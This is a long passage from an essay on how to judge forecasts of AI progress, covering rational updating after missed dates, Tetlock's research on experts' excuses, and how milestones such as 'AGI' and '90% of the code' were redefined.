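A missed date shows only that the milestone has not arrived, and other events may have provided more evidence by then. Suppose that under the fast theory, machines had a 90% chance of passing a certain test a year before the date, and under the slow theory, 30%. If machines fail the test, the probability of the fast theory falls from 50% to about 13%, lower than the missed date alone would have taken it. If they pass, it rises to 75%, and the missed date then lowers it only to 40%. (This assumes that the test result does not change the chance of the milestone arriving by the date under either theory.) Someone who looked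 only at the date would give the fast theory 18% in both cases.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes evidence that led analysts to expect slower progress without waiting for a predicted AGI date to pass. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared to come from giving them more time to think. Companies could not repeat that gain without making more and faster chips.

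Evidence can also bring a date forward. On a chart that Ord reproduces, the average Metaculus forecast went from AGI in about 50 years to AGI in about five, over a period of five years. Years without AGI can't by themselves make a median date earlier. Unless the mix of forecasters had changed, they must have been responding to signs of progress that more than offset the effect of five years without AGI.

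### Could anyone have predicted the revisions?

A judge can test a series of forecasts without knowing the right probability at any stage. If a forecaster says 60% today but expects to say 70% on average next month, she already has a reason to go higher. A rational forecaster's current probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each, so that her expected change is zero. Mathematicians call a series with this property a *martingale*.

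A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith derives limits from this rule. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% should therefore be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%.

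A forecast can be much more likely to fall than to rise even when its expected change is zero. A comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives the example of someone who rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days while others bet on whether a zero will come up. The chance starts at 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61% after the first roll, 57% after the second, and 0% after the last. On the first day, a bettor can be 90% sure that the number will fall, but she should not lower it in advance, because the 10% chance that it will jump to 100% keeps the expected value at 65% (0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 100 ≈ 65).

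The probability of "AGI by 2040" should drift down through years without news. A good forecaster would therefore make a series of small cuts if nothing happened, so a critic who finds ten in a row hasn't necessarily found a mistake.

Median dates are even less suited to this test. If the forecaster in the table recalculates at the end of each empty year, her median goes from the end of 2028 to the spring of 2029, then the autumn of 2029, then December 2030. Every revision is towards a later date, as anyone could have predicted. Average dates do not solve the problem. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that any series of averages, however erratic, could be very likely for a rational person if the spread of her beliefs is unknown. A list of dates like the one the *AI 2027* team has published is therefore not enough to show that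 a forecaster updated irrationally. Showing that also requires the forecaster's probabilities for a fixed deadline.

One contributor to *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?* came close to showing from his own past forecasts that he was slow to accept evidence. In 2015 he expected AGI in about 2025, and some seven years later his median was around 2030. He extrapolated that his median would be 2032.5 in 2029 and 2033.75 in 2032. If he expected those changes because he knew he was slow to accept evidence, he should have made them at once. But with a constant yearly chance of AGI, seven years without it would have moved his date by seven years, and he had moved it by five, so his record is no evidence that he was slow.

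Even when a trend in someone's revisions does reveal a mistake, it may not show whether they have updated too slowly or too much. A comment on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes a person who becomes a little more convinced of a new belief each time another acquaintance announces it. If the acquaintances all relied on the same evidence, she has counted it repeatedly and should undo some of her revisions, whereas someone who had updated too slowly should go further in the same direction.

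The test of direction is more informative when applied to many questions. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on the platform to see whether one day's change predicted the next. Overall, a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next, most clearly on questions that few people had answered. Random error probably explains this. As *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out in testing AI agents for similar faults, an error in one forecast pushes the change before it one way and the change after it the other way. The busiest questions showed slight momentum from one day to the next, and none over two days. This is reassuring about Metaculus, but a test over days could easily miss a community that takes years to accept what the evidence shows.

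### How far the probabilities should move

Augenblick and Rabin also devised a test based on the size of revisions. They define the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the forecaster is certain either way (p is 0 or 1). They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so a forecaster who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

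Two coin tosses illustrate the result. Before the tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

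If a probability changes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). The forecaster already knows 2p − 1, and her expected change is zero, so the product averages zero. On average, then, the movement equals the fall in uncertainty.

The test can detect irrational updating by one forecaster on one question only if her forecast swings a great deal. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has an expected movement of at most 0.25, so her total can exceed 5 no more than one time in twenty. Augenblick and Rabin use a more careful argument to lower that limit to 2.69, and their simulations suggest that the true figure is nearer 1.31. Each swing between 30% and 70% adds 0.16, so it takes seventeen swings to pass 2.69 and nine to pass 1.31. Few people have publicly changed their minds about AGI that often and by that much.

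A single history cannot show that a forecaster moved too little. If the milestone does not arrive in any of the twenty years, the forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance lowers her probability of arrival by 2040 from 50% to zero in steps of about two or three points. The squares of those steps add up to only 0.013, about a twentieth of the expected 0.25, even though she updated correctly. In the histories where the milestone does arrive, her probability jumps to 100%, and those large jumps raise the average to 0.25.

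Judging a forecaster takes many questions. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who gave new evidence somewhat too little weight. Their main test detected the fault 13% of the time with ten belief histories and 63% of the time with a hundred. A simpler test for drift in one direction detected it only 8% of the time with a hundred. They advise using their main test only when total movement, the sum of squared changes in probability, is at least 3. A forecaster who changed her AGI probability by ten points every year would need 300 years to reach that. It is more practical to look at her record on many questions that resolve sooner, though forecasting those well does not guarantee forecasting AGI well.

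Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. They found 20% more movement in the forecasts than the fall in uncertainty warranted. Random error in the stated probabilities also inflates this measure, but they calculated that the error would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half, so excess movement seems to be a personal habit. The organizers paid participants for taking part rather than for accuracy, which may have made the participants less careful.

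On this evidence, forecasters are at least as likely to overreact as to be stubborn. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will move their dates too far after one disappointing product release, and not far enough after a milestone misses a date by which their theory gave it an 80% chance of arriving.

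## Telling an explanation from an excuse: Tetlock's study of experts who missed

Experts who have missed badly usually have an explanation. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years studying the forecasts and explanations of people who analyze politics. He got the idea in the 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev rose to power in Moscow. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled that liberal advisers had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, while conservative advisers had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Both groups explained away their failed predictions. He called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure," an old term for a situation in which people learn nothing from events, however they turn out.

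To study the habit, Tetlock needed forecasts recorded before the event, so he recruited 284 experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). They typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. For each question they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Their forecasts were barely more accurate than giving every outcome the same chance, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends.

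For two earlier papers, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998) and *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), Tetlock went back to experts once the outcomes of their forecasts were clear. Some had forecast in 1988 how the Soviet Communist Party would change over the next five years, and others had forecast the future of white minority rule in South Africa. He asked them to rate, on a nine-point scale, how sound their reading of the situation had been. The ratings differed little between those who had been right, who averaged between 6.5 and 7.6 depending on the topic, and those who had been wrong, who averaged between 6.3 and 7.1.

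### How far the experts moved

High ratings after a miss can be rational, since a sound analysis can still produce a wrong forecast. The book therefore uses a stricter benchmark, in which an expert estimates three probabilities: that her view of the situation is correct, that the outcome will happen if it is correct, and that the outcome will happen if it is wrong. These determine how much confidence in her view she should lose if the forecast fails, by the same arithmetic as for two rival theories of AI progress.

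Tetlock compared two styles of thinking, using names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. *Hedgehogs* know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while *foxes* know many small things and distrust grand theories. Collins reports that when an outcome surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount the benchmark required, and hedgehogs by about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in a view that had just failed.

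These shares make a big difference once misses accumulate. A forecaster who thought the fast and slow theories of AI equally likely should have cut the fast theory from 50% to 18% after the missed date. A fox, moving 59% of the way, would have stopped at 31%, and a hedgehog, moving 19% of the way, would have stopped at 44%. After a second miss of the same kind, the correct probability is below 5%, but the fox would be at 18% and the hedgehog would still be at 38%, despite having lowered her estimate both times.

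Augenblick and Rabin found the opposite fault in the geopolitical forecasts they studied, which moved too much. The two results are compatible because the evidence differed. Those forecasters were adjusting the chance of an event as news came in, and much of that news was weak evidence, to which people tend to overreact. Tetlock's experts had to lower their confidence in their own view of the world after strong evidence against it, an outcome that was unlikely if that view was right. But his percentages depend on the numbers the experts supplied, and Collins suspects that many of the answers in the project were given without much thought. An expert who carelessly exaggerated how well an event would test her theory would then seem stubborn when she declined to abandon it.

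### Seven defences

Tetlock calls an explanation a *belief-system defence* if it leaves the forecaster's underlying theory unchanged. The 1999 paper describes the first five of the seven defences below, and the book adds the other two.

**The conditions were not met.** An economist who had promised that "shock therapy" would prevent hyperinflation could reply, after hyperinflation came, that no one had tried real shock therapy. Herbert Simon's "alibi" for his chess prediction was of this kind. He may well have been right that more work on computer chess would have produced a champion sooner, but he had predicted what would happen within ten years, which meant also predicting how hard people would work on the problem.

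*Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) reports a more general objection from the economist John Cochrane. He thinks nobody can do well at the unconditional forecasts Tetlock collected, and that hedgehogs excel at conditional ones, such as what a large stimulus would do to GDP. If so, Tetlock tested them on the wrong skill. That would be a good reason to make more forecasts conditional, but it would not excuse misses on forecasts that experts made without conditions. If a forecast's condition is never met, the forecast has not failed, but its author deserves no credit for it either.

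**An outside shock intervened.** The forecaster accepts that the forecast's conditions were met, but says that something unexpected broke the usual link between cause and effect. She might say, for example, that rapid privatization would have brought growth if the government had not mismanaged the money supply. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, mocked this defense in the manner of the economist Paul Krugman: "I overestimated the IQ of the Greek government." An AI forecaster might say that AGI would have come by 2030 if a war had not cut off the supply of advanced chips. That would be a good explanation if chips really had run short and the forecast had depended on them, but it would not excuse her for treating war as impossible. Anyone who forecasts several years ahead has to allow for some disruption, just as an economist who recommends a policy has to consider who will carry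 it out.

**It almost happened.** Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to become more authoritarian argued that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Those who had expected white rule to survive in South Africa said that it could easily have done so without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Suppose an AI company predicts that by the end of 2027 its system will complete a research project unaided. The system does everything except notice that its data are corrupt, and the company calls this a near miss.

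A real near miss should count less against a theory than a clear miss, but a forecaster who wants that leniency has to accept that clear misses then count more. In the earlier example of 100 cases, 10 of the misses came from the fast theory and 45 from the slow one. Suppose five of each were near misses. Then a near miss is no evidence either way, and the fast theory stays at 50%. After a clear miss, however, its probability falls to 11%, because only 5 of the 45 clear misses come from the fast theory. It would fall only to 18% if all misses were treated alike.

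Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, tested whether near misses mattered by rescoring old forecasts as though history had gone differently. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters had estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the rest, with an effect size of 0.40. Their lead grew slightly, to 0.43, when the researchers counted Iran as a nuclear power from 2008, and shrank to 0.36 when they added a wider arms race in the Middle East. In forecasts about borders, specialists had no lead, even when the researchers counted Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan as having seceded. These near misses did little to change who had forecast better, though the samples were small, with 13 forecasters in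 1988 and 34 in 1997.

A nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have changed the result. The specialists had thought one less likely than the others did, so their average score would have been worse than theirs, 0.85 against 0.73 on a scale where zero is perfect. A near miss therefore matters most when it concerns a disaster that the better forecasters had dismissed.

**The timing was off.** An expert could say that hardline communists may yet prevail in Moscow, or that the European Union may still fall apart. A supporter of Elon Musk could likewise say that AI smarter than any single human, which Musk expected by the end of 2025, is merely late. This can be true, and forecasters should usually move their median date later anyway when a year passes without the milestone. But without a new date, no event can contradict the claim that the milestone is merely late. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs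 complained that his questions covered too short a period and that the long-run trends were clear. Collins answers that the hedgehogs held very different ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about those trends. Similarly, a forecaster who expects AI to transform the economy and one who expects it to stall for good can both ask for more time, but at least one of them will be wrong.

**The subject is unpredictable.** This defence holds that politics is hard to forecast, so one failure should not count against the theory behind the forecast. Collins notes that people who had begun the project confident in their forecasting sounded like radical sceptics by the end. Marvin Minsky made a similar shift. In 1967 he confidently predicted "within a generation", but he later recalled a range of four to four hundred years. Many of Tetlock's experts also remembered giving the actual outcome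 a higher probability than they had. If AI is as unpredictable as Minsky's later range implies, his confidence in 1967 was unjustified.

**It was the right mistake to make.** Wrongly predicting that a country will build a nuclear weapon may do less harm than failing to warn about one that does. An AI safety researcher who predicted a catastrophe by 2027 could defend her warning the same way. This is often a good reason to take precautions, since people sensibly insure against events they don't expect. But it doesn't justify the forecast, because she could have said that the chance was 10% and that 10% was enough to justify acting. Tetlock tried several ways of adjusting the scores to reward this kind of caution, and according to Collins none of them closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes.

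A forecaster who defends her false alarms as prudence should at least be able to show that she misses fewer dangers than her calmer colleagues. The proliferation forecasts suggest how to check this. When the specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, against 45% for the other forecasters. When they gave it less than 50%, it happened 2% of the time, against 4% for the others. The specialists sounded fewer false alarms and missed fewer real dangers.

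**An unlikely event occurred.** CXO Advisory's review of the book lists this defence as "bad luck". American intelligence agencies could have used it after wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, since strong evidence can point to a false conclusion. An AI forecaster who gave a milestone a 90% chance and missed can say that the other 10% came up, and nobody can refute her from that case alone, though they may be able to from her wider record. If she has made twenty forecasts at 90%, about two should fail, and the chance of five or more failing through bad luck is only about 4%. This assumes that the forecasts are independent, but AI forecasts often aren't, since one wrong assumption about computing power could make all five fail.

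### Who used them

The experts who relied most on these defences had a high *need for closure*, meaning they seize on an available explanation and hold on to it against contrary evidence. Experts also tended to use more defences the more confident they had been in the original forecast. After a missed forecast, those who defended themselves strongly barely changed their confidence in their views, while those who did not defend themselves became less confident.

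This looks like self-protection, but an expert with good grounds for a theory would also be confident in it, explain its failures and keep it. Tetlock's evidence about past events makes that innocent explanation harder to accept. He asked experts about moments when history might have gone differently. According to one theory of international relations, states join forces against any state that grows too powerful, so Hitler was bound to lose. Supporters of the theory tended to reject the suggestion that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Hermann Göring had kept bombing airfields and radar stations. They most often replied to such suggestions that the change would have made little difference in the long run. Experts with a high need for closure were especially likely to say this, and also to say that their own failed forecasts had almost come true, so they treated history as easy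 to change only when it had contradicted them.

Foxes can give too much probability to detailed scenarios. In one exercise, Tetlock split the question of Canada's possible breakup into many such scenarios and asked for the probability of each. The answers should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158% overall and 209% for foxes. Even after the foxes adjusted their numbers to total 100%, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. People who readily imagine how things could have gone otherwise can end up believing too many stories, and an AI forecaster who works through dozens of detailed futures runs the same risk.

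Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme errors cancelled out. A forecasting community can therefore tolerate stubborn members if they are stubborn about different things, but their errors won't cancel out if they all hold the same theory of AI progress. CXO Advisory notes in its review that the media prefer decisive hedgehogs to foxes who hedge, so the public hears a skewed sample of forecasts.

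### When a defence is justified

Tetlock wrote in 1999 that each of the experts' defences could be correct in a particular case, although it was tempting to dismiss them all as "transparently defensive post hocery". *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* reprints a passage from a later book in which Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner accept one such defence. Their example shows that a forecaster can have a good explanation for a miss and still have been overconfident. The political scientist Robert Jervis had studied the intelligence failure over Iraq and judged the agencies' conclusion both reasonable and wrong. He also found errors that the agencies could have corrected, and they would have been less certain if they had.

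Tetlock and colleagues generalize the problem using an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Scientists can protect the central assumptions of a research program by giving up secondary ones when a result goes against them. This is often reasonable, because a secondary assumption may be the one at fault. But it also lets people accept welcome evidence if they can believe it, and unwelcome evidence only if they must. The researchers apply the point to their own field, where neither those who think long-range forecasting is possible nor those who think it is futile have said in advance what result would change their minds.

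### Four tests

**Did the forecaster state the condition beforehand?** The *AI 2027* team now does this by stating that it assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A condition first stated after the miss is a weaker explanation, because the forecaster can choose whichever one failed. It may still be true, since no one can list everything that might go wrong. Failing this test is therefore a reason to apply the other three more strictly.

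One way to tell an explanation from an excuse is to ask whether the forecaster would accept it from a rival. Tetlock's experts often said that their own predictions had nearly come true, but almost none of them said this about anyone else's. If an optimist thinks that AGI "almost" arrived in 2025, she should also be willing to let a sceptic say that it almost didn't arrive, once it has.

One way to tell an explanation from an excuse is to ask whether the forecaster would also have mentioned outside factors after a success. A forecaster who blames a miss on a chip shortage should give an unexpected glut of chips some of the credit for a hit. In Tetlock's study, experts whose forecasts came true mostly credited their own understanding of the basic forces at work. A forecaster who notices luck only when it is bad will grow more confident over time, however often she is wrong.

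**Does it change the next forecast?** Each defence, taken seriously, has consequences for what its user should predict next.

| Explanation of the miss | What the next forecast should contain |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | The condition, in writing, and its probability |
| An outside shock intervened | A delay that matches the disruption, and some allowance for another |
| It almost happened | A high chance of arrival soon |
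| The timing was off | A new date, and a reason why the old one was wrong |
| The subject is unpredictable | A much wider range of dates |
| It was the right mistake | The forecaster's real probability, apart from the case for precautions |
| An unlikely event occurred | Little change, and a record in which such misses are rare |

Simon's defense of his chess prediction does poorly on these tests. He stated the condition only after the miss, and if a computer had become champion by 1967 without the extra work, he would hardly have disowned the prediction for that reason. His revised estimate of forty years proved accurate, but about thirty-seven of those years had already passed when he gave it to Stewart. He was still willing to make all four predictions again, so the miss seems to have changed very little besides his date for chess.

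## Telling a changed milestone from a clarified one: "AGI" and "90% of the code"

All seven of Tetlock's defences concede that the predicted event did not happen. A forecaster can avoid this concession by redefining the milestone and grading a different event. Redefinition can look like clarification, which is legitimate and often necessary because nobody can fit every detail into a spoken sentence.

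To tell a changed milestone from a clarified one, a judge can write down two versions of it. The first is what a reasonable listener would have understood at the time, given the words, the question the forecaster was answering and the audience. The second is what someone later graded. The judge then checks whether any outcome would make one version true and the other false. If so, the change matters, and it counts as a clarification only if the original words allowed the second reading. The clarification is more convincing if the forecaster chose that reading before knowing which version would come true.

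### Ninety percent of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, the moderator asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whether AI would help people do more or leave them on the sofa living on a basic income, according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Amodei used programming as his example. He thought that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He said programmers would still decide what the software should do and how to design it.

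The question was about jobs in general and Amodei named no company, so a listener would have taken "the code" to mean code across the software industry. The first part of the prediction was due between June and September 2025. The second part was due in March 2026, but Amodei said only that it "may" happen, so it could hardly be wrong.

Across the industry, the 90% prediction failed. When The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it after six months, Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but other figures also fall far short of 90%. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) cites about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025, and a study published in January 2026 which found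 that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers shared on GitHub.

Amodei later narrowed his claim from the whole industry to a few companies, and then to some teams. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude really wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei answered "on many teams", but "not uniformly".

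Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* collects these statements and checks them. In it, Ryan Greenblatt charitably graded the prediction as if it had been about Anthropic alone. He estimated, partly from private conversations with employees, that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into the company's shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting every useful script, including single-use ones, would bring the company's share closer to 90% than to 50%. He concluded that the prediction was probably false.

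Amodei's original wording didn't specify whether throwaway scripts counted, so he could fairly have clarified that point. Nothing in it suggested that he meant only Anthropic. If AI had written 90% of the industry's code by September 2025 but only 60% of Anthropic's, he would surely have claimed success. A forecaster who would accept success under either version has two chances to be right.

Anthropic's later figures help date when the prediction came true on its narrower readings. Nolan reports that in January 2026 the engineer who runs Anthropic's coding product said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while a spokesperson said 70% to 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026. It explained that company leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also counted scripts and experimental code. The "90%-plus" that TechSpot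 quotes from the company's finance chief seems to be one of those estimates. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of code contributions, according to the amended stock-market prospectus described in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

| What "the code" covers | By September 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All code in the industry | Missed by a wide margin | No reliable total |
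| All lines merged at Anthropic | Missed; about 50% in October | Over 80% in May 2026, probably over 90% by September |
| Anthropic's code, including one-off scripts | Possibly true | 90% or more in 2026, by its leaders' estimates |
| Merged lines on some Anthropic teams | Probably true | True |

If "contributions" in the prospectus means roughly the same as merged code, Anthropic passed 90% about 14 to 18 months after Amodei predicted it would take three to six. Greenblatt had expected 9 to 15 months. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so Amodei was right about a very large change but wrong by about a year on its timing. His prediction was right in this sense only for his own company.

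A share of lines can also be misleading. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits the prediction a year after its writer saved it, expecting to laugh at it. He found it roughly right, but noticed that AI was producing a lot of software that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers write as much as before and AI adds nine times as many lines, AI's share is 90% even though it has replaced none of their work.

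The prospectus suggests how large this effect could be. Anthropic's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 90% of that code, the other 10% would still be about four and a half times the 2024 output. Engineers are surely not typing that much more, and Anthropic says that the lines it cannot attribute to Claude include automatically generated ones. But the example shows that a 90% share doesn't measure how much human work AI has taken over, which is what an audience worried about jobs would have wanted to know.

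### What OpenAI meant by AGI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." By that summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term", according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes a podcast interview from that December in which he proposed that everyone agree that "AGI kinda went whooshing by". He then defined the next goal, superintelligence, as a system that would make a better US president, company head or laboratory director than any person could, even one with AI's help.

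Altman had not missed a firm date. His claim to know how to build AGI included no deadline, and in late 2024 he said only that AGI might arrive in 2025. But in his podcast remarks he claimed success without using OpenAI's own standard. "We never defined that", he said of AGI, although the company's charter defines it by performance at economically valuable work. He also conceded that AGI "didn't change the world that much", which is hard to reconcile with the charter's definition, though a capable system could exist for some time before businesses made much use of it.

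Windows Central reports that Altman had already predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive within five years and have surprisingly little effect on society, so he did not invent the modest version of AGI after the fact. But he used "AGI" for two different milestones, and when he said in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build it, he did not make clear which one he meant.

Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman that dropping the term helps OpenAI avoid regulation while it builds ever more powerful models. Goldman thinks the disappointing launch of GPT-5 that August was a main reason the industry stopped talking about AGI. Outsiders can compare what Altman said with the charter, though they can't easily establish his motives.

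A lot of money depended on how AGI was defined in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Under one clause, if OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose some of its access to future technology. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and by August 2025 it was reportedly pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal. According to Goldman, people inside OpenAI had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder to declare AGI later.

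The clause gave OpenAI a reason to keep the standard loose and Microsoft a reason to want a strict standard or no clause at all. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This took the decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from it, but the experts would still need a definition. Altman's podcast remark that "we built AGIs" therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had reached AGI under the contract.

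Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term AGI had stopped being useful, regardless of anyone's motives. She compares it to a cloud of related ideas. While AI was far from all of them, the term pointed in a clear enough direction, and people could assume that a machine would meet the various definitions at about the same time. But AI turned out to be much better at some things than at others. By 2026 it had met some definitions and was well short of others, so some serious people could claim that AGI had arrived while others expected it to take another decade.

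Toner would have dropped the term "AGI" as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was already general in a way earlier systems were not. She recommends naming the event that matters, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Her argument supports Altman's complaint about the word but also counts against his earlier use of it, because "AGI" was already ambiguous when he said he was confident of building it. Forecasters can reasonably stop using a vague term in new predictions, but they should still say what they meant by it in old ones.

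### When sceptics raise the bar

Optimists have the opposite complaint, that sceptics abandon each test as soon as a machine passes it. Their favorite example is the Turing test. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested judging a machine by whether people questioning it in writing could tell it from a human. He also predicted that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

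No machine had reliably managed that by 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time, then say which was the human. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Turing's milestone had been reached about twenty-five years late, and many people responded that the test did not measure intelligence.

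Some of them had been saying so for decades. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could hold a convincing conversation without understanding any of it, and someone who agreed with him then and still does has not raised their standard. Someone who cited machines' failure at the test as proof that they could not think, then lost interest once they passed, has raised theirs. A judge needs to follow individuals, because if one critic says that machines will never play great chess and another later says that they will never write well, "the sceptics" seem to have changed their standard even though neither critic did.

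Replacing a milestone with a harder one can also be the right response to evidence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could do nothing else. Chess required less than Hofstadter had thought, so it made sense to stop treating it as a test of general intelligence. But someone who has made this mistake should be less sure that the next ability they choose requires general intelligence. If they have discarded several tests, they should name the next one before a machine passes it and say what they would conclude if one did.

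Metaculus avoided some of this trouble by writing two questions with different standards. One is when a "weakly general" AI will exist. A single system has to pass a text-only Turing test of the kind once used in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. It must correctly answer 90% of a set of questions about what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and match the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

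The other question, about the first general AI system, is much harder. It requires a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine, the assembly of a complicated model car, and high scores on exam questions and programming problems. A forecaster who decides that the first list is too easy can use the second without changing how anyone grades the first. The drawback of fixed lists is that a system most people would call general could fail for years because nobody had trained it to play one old video game.

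### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In March 2025, the month of Amodei's talk, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research quotes a fuller description from Amodei, in which such a system can also do anything a person can do at a computer, more skillfully than the most capable humans. It can work alone for weeks, and its developers can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

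In his talk that month, Amodei gave a wider range for much the same milestone. He put it two, three or "maybe four" years away, with 70% or 80% confidence, which means March 2027 to March 2029. If it hasn't been reached by the middle of 2027, critics will probably quote the official forecast and defenders will probably quote the talk. A fair judge would record both forecasts and grade them separately.

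Greenblatt proposed a test in late 2025, well before either deadline. He argued that powerful AI must, at a minimum, be able to do virtually all AI research and development without human help and automate most remote scientific and office work. If AI plainly can't do any of this by the start of July 2027, Anthropic's official forecast has failed. He gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. Someone who trusted the two views equally should lower her confidence in Anthropic's view to 35% after a miss, or raise it to 89% after a success.

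As of early December 2026 the forecast has not lapsed, and progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected. The trend he relied on implied that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 16 hours. Anthropic reports that METR, which measures this, found that an Anthropic model had reached at least that level by the middle of the year. Greenblatt also sketched the progress that Anthropic's forecast would require, which included research engineers working 1.8 times as fast by March 2026. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff that month, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, and output is not quite the same as speed, but the company does not appear to be behind Greenblatt's sketch.

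The next steps are much harder. In Greenblatt's sketch, AI does virtually all research engineering by December 2026 and virtually all AI research and development by February 2027. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude led only about a quarter of that work at Anthropic in September. According to the prospectus, Anthropic may be about to reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", but that is a different and lower milestone.

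Anthropic's leaders have also begun to give later dates. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei still thought such systems could emerge in 2026 or 2027, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. In May his co-founder Jack Clark gave a chance of 60% or more that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It would be odd if Clark also gave a 50% chance by early 2027, because nearly two more years of rapid progress might then add as little as ten percentage points. By June, Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, thought powerful AI likely if existing trends continued for "only a year or two longer", or until between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

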